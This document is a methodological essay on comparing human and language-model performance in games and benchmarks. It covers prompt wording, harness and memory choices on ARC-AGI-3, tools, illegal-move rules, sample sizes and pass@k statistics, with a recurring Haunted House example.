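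The models may also have known much of the manual already. *Zork* is almost 50 years old, and the internet is full of guides to it. One model wrote in its reasoning that the game's maze "has a specific solution". The word "Zork" in the basic prompt could therefore give a model much more information than it would give a person who had never heard of the game. Gerrits suspects that the manual would help people a great deal, but he tested no people.

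*The Black Stories Experiment* (Smid, Rademaker and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 on Black Stories, a game in which the player is given the strange ending of a story and asks yes-or-no questions to find out what happened. The researchers altered 12 published stories so that GPT-4 would not recognise them, and replaced one that it recognised anyway. They recruited only people who already knew the game, because GPT-4 had probably encountered it in training. People and GPT-4 received the same rules and played entirely by text message, so people couldn't pick up clues from the experimenter's voice or face.

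One remaining difference was that the experimenters told people they could ask for hints, but the rules they gave GPT-4 didn't mention hints. GPT-4 never asked for one, so the experimenters stepped in when they thought it needed help. Smid and colleagues describe the lack of requests as a limitation of the model, but the omission from the rules may explain it.

This affected the score. GPT-4 needed 46 questions on average and people needed 45. But the score adds six questions for every hint, and GPT-4 received 4.2 hints on average, while people received 2.7. GPT-4's final score was therefore about ten questions worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all of that gap came from hints that GPT-4 had not requested.

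In other cases, researchers need different wording to give people and models the same information. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. People earned points, which the researchers converted into a cash bonus. For the models, they changed "points" to "cents" to give a similar incentive. In a second game, they replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z because earlier research had found that models favour some of the usual words. Both changes are sensible, but a smaller run with the original words would show whether the changes affected the results.

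Another change to the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average payoff per round rose from 0.371 to 0.556, about equal to the human average of 0.545. But they didn't ask people to make predictions. A figure caption also suggests that the prediction determined the model's move, in which case the software did part of the reasoning. The newer GPT-5 averaged 0.533 with the ordinary prompt, so better models may need less of this help.

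*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the prompt removed one difference between people and GPT-5 but not another. Partners took turns describing abstract figures for the other to pick out of a grid. GPT-5 had the same instructions as people, plus rules for formatting its replies. Over the game, pairs of people shortened their descriptions from 20 words to six by settling on short names for the figures. Pairs of GPT-5 copies only shortened theirs from 58 words to 56.

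The researchers then told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. When it played with a person, the pair's messages were now about as short as those of two people, but the pair still chose the right figure less often. So the earlier messages were long at least partly because of the instructions, but changing the instructions didn't fully solve the pair's trouble understanding each other. Unlike GPT-5, people shortened their messages without being told to. A researcher who wants to know whether players discover such shortcuts shouldn't put them in the prompt.

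### How much the wording matters

A model can play a game differently when the same rules are worded differently. In *MEMO* (2026), models played Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, under five descriptions of the same rules. One was written for a gladiator, another for a spy and a third in a friendly, casual tone. The style alone changed which model won some pairings and how the models ranked. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews many similar effects, including those of changing a prompt's layout or the order of its examples.

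The size of the effect varies. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) measured how well models imitate people in psychology studies, and rewrote one prompt in two other ways without changing its content. The scores differed by up to 13.3 percentage points. Clearer prompts may reduce the problem. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 variants and found that the prompts with the best results also tended to give the most consistent ones. Precise terms and explicit instructions about what to do helped most. Neither study used games, so the numbers may not carry over, but researchers can measure the effect in their own game like this:

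1. **List every fact that each side receives.** Include what people learn from the screen, the practice round and the staff, as well as what they read.
2. **Try the text on both sides.** Ask a few people and the model to explain the rules, and rewrite anything that either gets wrong. As Lampinen notes, if researchers improve the human instructions through pilot tests, they may have to improve the prompt as well. Use layouts that won't appear in the real test.
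3. **Write several versions with the same facts.** Assign them at random to people as well as to the model's attempts.
4. **Report the result for each version.** Give the average and the spread, and don't pick the best version after seeing the scores.

Suppose a model plays Haunted House 25 times with each of four versions and escapes 5, 6, 9 and 12 times, for success rates of 20%, 24%, 36% and 48%. Its average of 32% is about the same as the 31.6% of people who escaped in Study 1, but someone who had used only the last version would conclude that the model easily beats them.

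Even if the wording made no difference, the best and worst of four groups of 25 attempts would typically differ by about 19 percentage points. A difference of 28 points is therefore only weak evidence that the wording matters. The same percentages from 100 attempts with each version would be strong evidence.

### Writing the rules of Haunted House for both sides

The project's README for *Haunted House* contains most of what a player needs, but a fair test has to settle some details that it leaves open. A shared text could look like this:

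> The house has nine rooms, in columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from top to bottom. You start in C1, which also has the exit. One room contains a ghost and another contains a key. You win by finding the key and returning to C1, however many moves you take. You lose if you enter the ghost's room. On each turn, you give the code of the room you want to enter, which must be directly above, below, left or right of yours. When you enter a room, you may see a message. "Nearby" means in a room that you could enter on your next move. You will see a message that the key is nearby only if the ghost is nearby too. There is no message in C1 before your first move. The ghost does not move unless a message tells you so.

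The README explains what "nearby" means, but a player who saw only the message could wrongly take it to include diagonal rooms. After a warning in B1, this player would think the ghost could be in A1, A2, B2 or C2, when it could only be in A1 or B2. They would have no reason to think C2 was safe, and might walk into B2 after reasoning sensibly from a misunderstood rule.

The person's version might then add:

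> Type the code in the box and press Enter. You will play a short practice round first, and you can ask the experimenter about the rules. You will receive a bonus if you escape.

And the model's version might add:

> You may reason before you answer. Put the room code alone on the last line of your reply, for example: B1

These additions don't all matter equally:

| Difference | Why it could matter | What to do |
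|---|---|---|
| Format of the answer | A model could choose the right room and lose the move because the harness can't find the code | Keep the extra instruction, since the text box does the same job for people |
| Permission to reason | People can think before they type, but some models give only a move unless the prompt invites more | Keep it |
| Practice round | People see how the game responds before their result counts | Give the model the same round and keep the record in its prompt, or remove it for both |
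| Questions | An answer can settle a rule that the model has to guess | Add the answer to the shared text, or allow no questions |
| Bonus | People have an extra reason to keep trying | Report it, and test whether mentioning a reward changes the model's play |

Researchers need to choose the content of the practice round carefully. A row of three rooms with a key at the far end and no ghost would teach players how to enter a move, collect the key and return to the exit. A round in which the player retreats from a warning and approaches from another side would also teach the game's main strategy. Researchers could use either round if people and models both receive it, but after the second, they could no longer conclude from a success that the player worked out the strategy alone.

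Researchers with enough resources can test people and models both with and without the practice round to measure how much each group gains from it. The grammar study could not measure this gain for people because all of its human participants had completed the training.

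## Matching the interface, memory and tools

People and models that have read the same rules still differ in interface, memory and tools. A person looks at a screen, remembers the last few moves without trying and presses a key, while a model depends on its harness to show it the game, keep track of earlier moves and carry out its actions. The harness also determines whether the game appears as a picture, a grid of numbers or a description, how long the model may think, and what happens when it sends an invalid move.

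ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence of how much the choice of interface, memory and tools matters, because several teams have run the same models on its games in different harnesses.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, every model gets the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it will see its whole reply again on the next turn. The model can therefore leave itself notes. Many models also reason privately before they reply, but this reasoning disappears after each move.

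A second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older part of a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
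| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter. Two researchers using the same games could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether longer reasoning helps Astra.

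The bottom row is odd because, in the standard harness, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The row also suggests that retained reasoning is not the only reason for the Provider Adapter's advantage. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the score was still more than 60 points higher with the adapter.

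Astra's best-known result against people is that it used fewer moves than the median finisher on 96% of levels, using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. In the standard harness, it falls well short of that human baseline but probably still beats the average tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the people in ARC Prize's study averaged 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private games on which Astra scored 62.7%.

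### Should a model keep its memory?

OpenAI objected to the standard harness in July 2026, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly in it. OpenAI's researchers read the model's attempts and found that it was working out the game from scratch at every move. It had access to its past moves and short notes about them, but not to the plans behind them.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell. People who played the public games while thinking aloud took about 950 moves on average.

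When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

ARC Prize gives three main arguments for its standard harness. Every provider's model plays through the same interface, so the scores are easier to compare. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. A minimal harness also limits how much its designers can add their own ideas about how to play.

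OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that its own products keep that reasoning. A score measured without it therefore reflects a setup that hardly anyone uses. Keeping it also makes the comparison with people fairer, because a person who forms a theory on the third move still remembers it on the fourth by default.

If people had the same handicap, a new person would make each move after reading the previous players' notes and a record of recent moves. A group playing this way might solve some games, but few researchers would treat its score as a measure of what one person can do. The analogy isn't exact, since copies of one model probably understand each other's notes better than strangers would. The Provider Adapter may instead favor the model, which can reread an old screen exactly when a person can't. Still, it seems the fairer of the two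 for comparing models with people.

The answer is less clear for comparisons between models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that the tester reports them and the cost. He also acknowledges that models may then no longer compete on equal terms, because providers offer different settings.

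ARC Prize now publishes both results. The most recent ones show that the harness can change which model comes first:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

All of these scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) except Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table. That table doesn't name the harness, but its figures for the other two models match their Provider Adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably a Provider Adapter score too. If so, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in one harness and trails it by two in the other.

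A list that mixes the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, but some of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

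### Help from the people who build the harness

A harness can contain as much human knowledge as its designers choose to include. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that needs no intelligence to score 100% on the public games, because it replays moves that people had made.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model write code to search and process the record of its own moves. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of the game tr87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with and without it. *ARC-AGI-3* presents these results as evidence that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to new games.

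The evidence on whether harnesses carry over to new games is mixed. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the full public set. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three. The 97.1% on tr87 therefore looks like a harness carrying over to a new game, but the same didn't happen on bp35. People also find bp35 hard, since only two of 14 solved it.

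A searchable record would help with many tasks. Other harnesses also give the model a method for solving the task. Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, against 13.33% in the standard harness. Part of the rise came from extra attempts, because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

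Schema's method is sensible advice for approaching an unfamiliar game, but ARC Prize's human testers got no advice. Researchers who want to compare people with a model in such a harness could explain the same method to a random half of the people. If the advice helps them too, researchers should compare advised people with advised models.

Scores with different harnesses sometimes also come from different games. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The first figure matches the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and ARC Prize's official scores always come from private games. A comparison table by the independent researcher Harsidak Singh Banwait lists AVO's 100% as a result on the easier public games. The harness probably accounts for most of such a large difference, but we can't tell from these two scores how much.

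### Pictures, numbers and words

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture and can tell at a glance where a wall ends. In OpenAI's tests, the model got each screen as text and had to work out from thousands of symbols which cells touch each other.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tried four versions of the first level of one game on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

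- With a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and ran out before finishing.
- With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves.
- With a picture and a written description of the layout, it took 12.
- When it could also write and run code, it took six. The human baseline is about ten.

Banwait ran each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little. But the difference between failing after 200 moves and finishing within 24 is large enough that anyone who uses number grids should repeat the test.

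*ARC-AGI-3* argues instead that the text format does not hold models back, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on tr87 through that same format. The two findings can both be true, because the Duke harness let the model process the grid with code, which may have helped it get around a format that it reads badly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also nearly tripled while the screens remained text, so the format was not the only obstacle.

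In another test on a harder level, Gemini ran out of moves when it had only screenshots. It finished in six moves once Banwait added a briefing on what each object was and how the game worked. Banwait concludes that the model could plan well enough and had only misperceived the situation. But the briefing also gave away the rules, and discovering the rules is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests. A fairer test of perception would list the shapes on the screen and their positions without explaining what the shapes do.

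Researchers can also change what people see, for example by having them play from a grid of numbers, which would show how much of their advantage comes from the picture. In Haunted House everyone plays from text, so this difference doesn't arise.

### Tools and thinking time

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could run its own code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where patrols would move, and compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize says that such results measure the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

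The same objection applies, more weakly, to the standard harness, because the notes that a model carries from move to move serve as a scratch pad. Astra filled its notes with coordinates, turn counts and ordered lists of planned changes, in a compact notation of its own. A person without pen and paper has to remember such a plan. So under the standard harness, the model lacks one kind of memory that people have, but has another that ARC Prize's testers lacked. DiG-bench reduced this second difference by recommending pen and paper to its human players.

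Some tools replace the ability a researcher wants to measure. A notepad in Haunted House helps a player remember the warnings, but the player must still work out what they imply. A program that lists every room where the ghost could be does that reasoning for the player. If the model writes the program during the game, its success shows that it understood the problem well enough to automate it. That ability is different from keeping a map in mind, and people without a computer have no chance to show it.

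Thinking time is harder to equalise. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning or tool use as moves, so a model can reason for any length of time without lowering its score, while people had to stop after 30 minutes on a game. Costs give a rough idea of the difference in resources. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

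Astra might have done well with much less reasoning, as it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. Memory also saved tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and time. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished almost four times as fast.

ARC Prize's 2026 competition limited each entry to nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. The competition set had 55 games, so entries had about ten minutes per game, less than people had. Faisal reports that the winning entry, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. But the teams had months to build programs for this kind of game, while the people in the testing centre arrived unprepared.

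A time limit does not control how quickly people play within it. In a small board-game tournament in 2025, the organiser's friends and relatives had up to five minutes for each move against four OpenAI models. One player began to rush because GPT-3.5-Turbo replied so quickly, and slowed down only after the organiser told her she didn't have to keep up. A fixed delay before every reply would have removed this pressure.

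### What happens after an illegal move

An illegal move is one that the rules forbid or that the game cannot parse. In Haunted House, a move from C1 to B2 is illegal because the rules forbid diagonal moves, and the reply "towards the stairs" is illegal because the game cannot parse it. The experimenter can block illegal moves in advance, ask for another move, count the turn as wasted, or end the game.

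This choice can matter more than the player's skill. Suppose a model always knows which room to enter next and needs eight moves to escape, but one reply in ten is illegal for reasons unrelated to its reasoning:

| Rule | What happens | Escapes | Average moves in a successful escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The player chooses from a list of legal rooms | 100% | 8 |
| Asked again | The game requests another move | 100% | 8 |
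| Counted | The player stays put and uses up a turn | 100% | 8.9 |
| Forfeited | The game ends at once | 43% | 8 |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. In a longer game with the same error rate, only about 1.5% of attempts would get through 40 moves.

In the board-game tournament, a player lost the match only after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row. If half of a model's attempts were illegal, the chance of 21 in a row at any one turn would be about one in two million. Such a model would almost never forfeit, and its results would look like those of a model that never broke a rule. The rule is reasonable for testing how well a model chooses among legal moves, but poor for testing whether it can keep track of the board.

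Blocking an illegal move and asking the player to choose again can also reveal information. If a player in B1 sees buttons for A1, B2 and C1, they don't have to keep track of which rooms connect to B1, which is part of what Haunted House tests. An error message that lists the legal rooms gives the same help. The message "That move is not possible. Choose again." gives less.

Sometimes the interface prevents people from making illegal moves that models can make. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), players gathered evidence by choosing among four buttons, some of which were temporarily covered. People played a graphical version that accepted only valid choices. Models played in text, so they could name a covered button, answer with something that wasn't a button, or fail to answer.

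Guiomar and colleagues recognise that their rates of invalid choices measure how well models comply with the task, not a difference between models and people. They also found that longer reasoning mainly helps models draw conclusions, and this result held when they excluded every game with an invalid choice during evidence-gathering.

To compare illegal moves directly, researchers need to give people and models the same freedom to make them. In Haunted House, researchers could have people type room codes instead of pressing buttons, and respond to their errors in the same way as to the models' errors. If they prefer buttons, they can at least record clicks on blocked ones. In either case, they should record unreadable replies separately from forbidden moves, because an unreadable reply may only mean that the harness failed to find the move in the text.

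### Testing whether the interface causes the gap

Researchers can measure how much an interface feature matters by changing only that feature. They should test the change on both people and models wherever possible, since a change that helps both equally cannot explain the gap between them.

Suppose the Haunted House researchers suspect that models lose because they forget earlier warnings. They could make one version that shows every message so far and another that shows only the latest. People would see or not see a list of old messages on the screen, and the harness would send the model either the full history or the latest message alone. With 100 different people and 100 attempts by a model in each version, the invented results might be:

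| | Latest message only | All messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who escape | 32% | 36% | +4 points |
| Model's attempts that escape | 5% | 30% | +25 points |
| Gap | 27 points | 6 points | −21 points |

Showing all the messages removed 21 of the 27 points, so most of the original gap came from access to old messages. The 95% interval for this reduction is wide, from about 5 to 37 points. A study with only 20 plays in each cell could not have shown that the gap had changed. Showing all the messages also does not affect the two sides equally, because people remember some messages even when the screen hides them. This difference helps explain the gap, so the researchers should report it and not correct for it.

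Researchers can test other features in the same way, by giving or withholding a notepad, or by showing a map with the player's position. A few features are harder to vary in humans. Researchers can't make a person forget their reasoning between moves, so they can vary retained reasoning only for the model, unless they run a human relay.

Changing one feature at a time can miss an effect that depends on two of them. If ARC Prize had tested reasoning effort only in the Provider Adapter, it would have concluded that effort hardly affects Astra's performance. When researchers have reason to think two features interact, as memory and thinking time do, they should test all four combinations.

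## One attempt or many

In Study 1 of *Haunted House*, 98 people produced one result each, but the 140 model results came from only seven models.

The human results vary partly because some people are better at such puzzles than others, and partly because of luck, since anyone can meet the ghost on the first move. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so fresh copies can play differently even with the same prompt and layout. Twenty attempts by one model show how much its results vary from game to game, but not how other models would do, just as one person playing 20 times wouldn't show how other people would do.

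Pooling attempts from several models doesn't solve this. Suppose seven models make 20 attempts each and escape 20 times in total. One model may have escaped every time and the others never, or each may have escaped about three times. The pooled rate is 14% in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether any model escapes reliably. Researchers should therefore report each model's results separately.

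Repeated attempts may also be nearly identical. Haunted House allows only two first moves, and a model that always starts with B1 could play the same losing game 20 times. *RuleSmith* (2026) checks for this in a system where language models play a small strategy game so that designers can adjust the rules until both sides win equally often. In 300 games under the same rules, the models opened with only 11 different combinations of actions, but their first three turns went 229 different ways. Researchers could similarly count the different routes through the house.

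### How certain the Haunted House result is

For one escape in 140 attempts, the 95% interval is about 0.1% to 3.9%, far below the people's 23% to 41%, but that calculation treats the seven models as one player. It is better to compare each model with the people. If the researchers divided the attempts equally, which the abstract doesn't confirm, each model had 20. One model then escaped once and six never did:

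| Escapes in 20 attempts | 95% interval for the model's true rate | One-sided p-value against 31 of 98 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 17% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.1% to 25% | 0.009 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. For the model that escaped once, the test pools the results of all 118 plays, 32 escapes and 86 failures. If the model were as good as the people, its 20 results would be like a random draw from this pool, and such a draw contains at most one escape only 0.9% of the time.

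Because the upper limit is 17%, 20 failures don't prove that a model can never escape. A model that escapes one time in six will fail 20 times in a row about 3% of the time. But even 17% is well below the human rate, and chance is unlikely to explain seven results this low.

Sampling error is therefore a smaller problem for this study than the doubts about how the researchers recruited people and prompted the models.

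### Counting players, not answers

Researchers have to decide what counts as one independent result, which statisticians call the unit of analysis. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people each answered the same 300 questions, and 85.3% of their 1,500 answers were correct. If those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the human score would be about 1.8 points either way.

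In this case the five annotators' scores hardly differed, ranging from 84.3% to 86.7%. But all five may still differ from the public, and the 1,500 answers can't show whether they do.

Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, while each model's score is an average of five runs. Repeating the runs makes a model's average steadier but doesn't make the human average any more certain. If individual human scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the confidence interval around the human average would be almost eight points either way. The SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people beat every tested model. The best model in that comparison scored 81.9%, only 1.8 points below the human average, and nine people are too few to establish a gap that small.

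The same number of answers can also mean different things for people and models. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) used a text game in which players must work out who knows what is in a box or a bag. Each model saw 26 scenarios ten times, and ten people saw each scenario once. Each model and the group of people therefore gave 260 answers, and at the same score a standard calculation would give them equally wide error bars. But the model's error bars describe variation in that one model, while the human ones are supposed to describe people in general and come from ten volunteers from Slack channels about AI alignment.

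Ackerman suspects that these volunteers are cleverer and more attentive than most people. He therefore uses their answers only to check that the scenarios are clear and doable, and avoids fine comparisons with models. His main contrast is large enough to hold despite this bias. People did well at noticing when they lacked information, while models that had to answer without first reasoning in writing did no better than chance.

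### What a single attempt hides

A success rate from single attempts can't show whether everyone has the same modest chance or whether a few people nearly always succeed. Suppose each person in the Haunted House study had played a second time, with a new layout and nothing learned from the first. Three very different groups of people would give the same result on the first try:

| | First try | At least once in two tries | Both times |
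|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 31.6% chance | 32% | 53% | 10% |
| Half have a 60% chance and half a 3% chance | 32% | 45% | 18% |
| A fixed 31.6% always escape | 32% | 32% | 32% |

The people who escaped in the first group were just luckier than the others, while those who escaped in the last group have an ability that the others lack. This difference matters for any claim about what "people" can do. The last group is plausible, since the players in Moore and colleagues' persuasion game also split into those who mostly won and those who mostly lost.

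The same uncertainty affects models when a game has several layouts. A model that escapes in 30% of attempts may escape 30% of the time from every layout, or always from three layouts in ten and never from the rest. Researchers need several attempts at each layout to distinguish these cases. With people, they need several games per person, so learning can affect the results.

### Success at least once

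Researchers who test models on programming often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. After eight attempts, its chance is 34%, already higher than the 32% of people who escaped from the haunted house. A headline comparing the model's 64% with the people's 32% would be misleading, because the 64% allows the model 20 attempts, while each person had one.

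In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The researchers make *n* attempts, count the successes *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With one success in 20 attempts, there are 15,504 ways to choose five attempts, and 11,628 of them leave out the success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 25%.

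Putting the measured rate of 5% into the first formula gives 22.6%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k. The pass@k curve flattens as *p* rises, so underestimating *p* by two points lowers the result more than overestimating it by two points raises it.

The better method still needs enough attempts. With 20 attempts and *k* = 20, the only possible selection is all 20 attempts, so the estimate can only be 0% or 100%. If Claude 3 Opus had 20 attempts at Haunted House, its single escape would give it a pass@20 of 100%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) requires that *n* be reasonably large compared with *k* and that the attempts be independent. Attempts are not independent if the player remembers the last game.

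*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that pass@k adds no information for a single problem, because it can be calculated from the one-try success rate. It does add information across many problems. A model that always escapes from three layouts in ten and never from the other seven has a pass@10 of 30%, while a model with a 30% chance on every layout has a pass@10 of 97%.

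Pass@k makes sense when someone can recognise a success and throw away the failures. For example, a programmer can run ten model-written versions of a program through a set of tests and keep one that works. Pass@k also suits testing whether a model can do something at all. The human equivalent is the share of puzzles that at least one person solved, such as the 790 of 800 in H-ARC. The number of tries per puzzle should then be similar for humans and models. In Haunted House, a player who has walked into a ghost can't go back and keep a better attempt, so the one-try rate is the more natural measure.

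### Success every time

Users often need a model to succeed on every attempt, not just one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

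To estimate the probability that *k* attempts at a question all succeed, the researchers replace the failures in the formula with successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include a success. Its pass^4 is only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, because most sets of four include the failure. The main score in the study is stricter still and requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, or 16 in total:

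| Model | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

If judged on at least one success, the three models are almost equal. On 16 successes in a row, they are very far apart.

If errors were random, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% accuracy would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. The real figure is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on the same few questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Getting a question wrong every time looks like a missing ability, at least for that question, while getting it right sometimes shows that the model can find the answer, but not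 reliably.

In this study, four people each answered one question from every family, once, and were right 90.8% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with Claude Opus 5.5's 63.0%, which is for getting all 16 tries right. On one try, the model scored 91.2%. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right only 21% of the time.

Even the one-try figures do not compare people and models fairly. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the four people solved it, which raised the human score from 80.3%. They had also chosen questions that earlier models sometimes failed. They collected the human answers to check that the questions were easy, which is reasonable, but the study does not measure how consistent people are.

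Such a measure would be hard to get by asking people the same question repeatedly, since someone who sees it four times will probably remember their first answer. The researchers would have to give people the variants instead, preferably on different days.

### People learn between games

A fresh copy of a model starts each game with no memory of earlier games. People remember theirs, so when both play repeatedly, only the human average includes the effect of practice.

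*RuleSmith* shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Three of its authors each played 40 games against two sizes of a small language model, with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger. Most of the models' 17 wins came in a person's first games, before that person had paid attention to the scoring rules, even though all three players had helped to develop the game.

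The paper doesn't give the number of early losses. Suppose the three people had nine of their 17 losses, in total, during their first five games each. They would have won six of those 15 games (40%) and 97 of the 105 later ones (92%). The overall rate of 86% would describe neither a beginner nor an experienced player.

The researchers played against the two models in random order, without knowing which was which. This spread their learning evenly across the models, so the design works well for comparing the models with each other, but it doesn't remove the effect of learning from the comparison between people and models. *RuleSmith* also warns against treating repeated games by the same few players as independent samples from the human population.

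In Haunted House, a person who remembers the ghost's room from an earlier game no longer has to interpret the warnings. A new layout removes this advantage, but the person still understands the rules better the second time.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to let each person play a game only once, as ARC Prize did. The organiser of the small board-game tournament in 2025 did the same, because the models couldn't learn from one game to the next. He thought this put people at a large disadvantage, since nobody masters a game on the first try. People still learned within single games. In a game the organiser had invented, one player kept losing her pieces by accident, then worked out a strategy and won.

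Whether the rule is unfair depends on what the researchers want to know. Suppose people escape in 30% of their first games, 45% of their second, 55% of their third, and 60% of their fourth and fifth, while fresh copies of a model escape 40% of the time. The model leads by ten percentage points in the first game, but people average 50% over all five and lead by ten. Someone who needs a player for an unfamiliar situation should look at the first game, while someone who will use the same player every day should look at the later ones. In that second case, the model should also have a chance to learn.

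### Equal time is not equal tries

Giving both sides the same time doesn't solve the problem, because models are often much faster. If a person needs eight minutes for a game and a model needs 30 seconds, the model can play 16 games in the same time. If its chance of escaping is 5% in each game, it has a 56% chance of escaping at least once.

The time limit can also determine whether humans or models score higher. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks for human experts and AI agents. With two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agent. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. A study with only one time limit would have found only one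 of these three results. The results describe the agents of 2024, not current ones.

A recent METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), suggests a better way to report time. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

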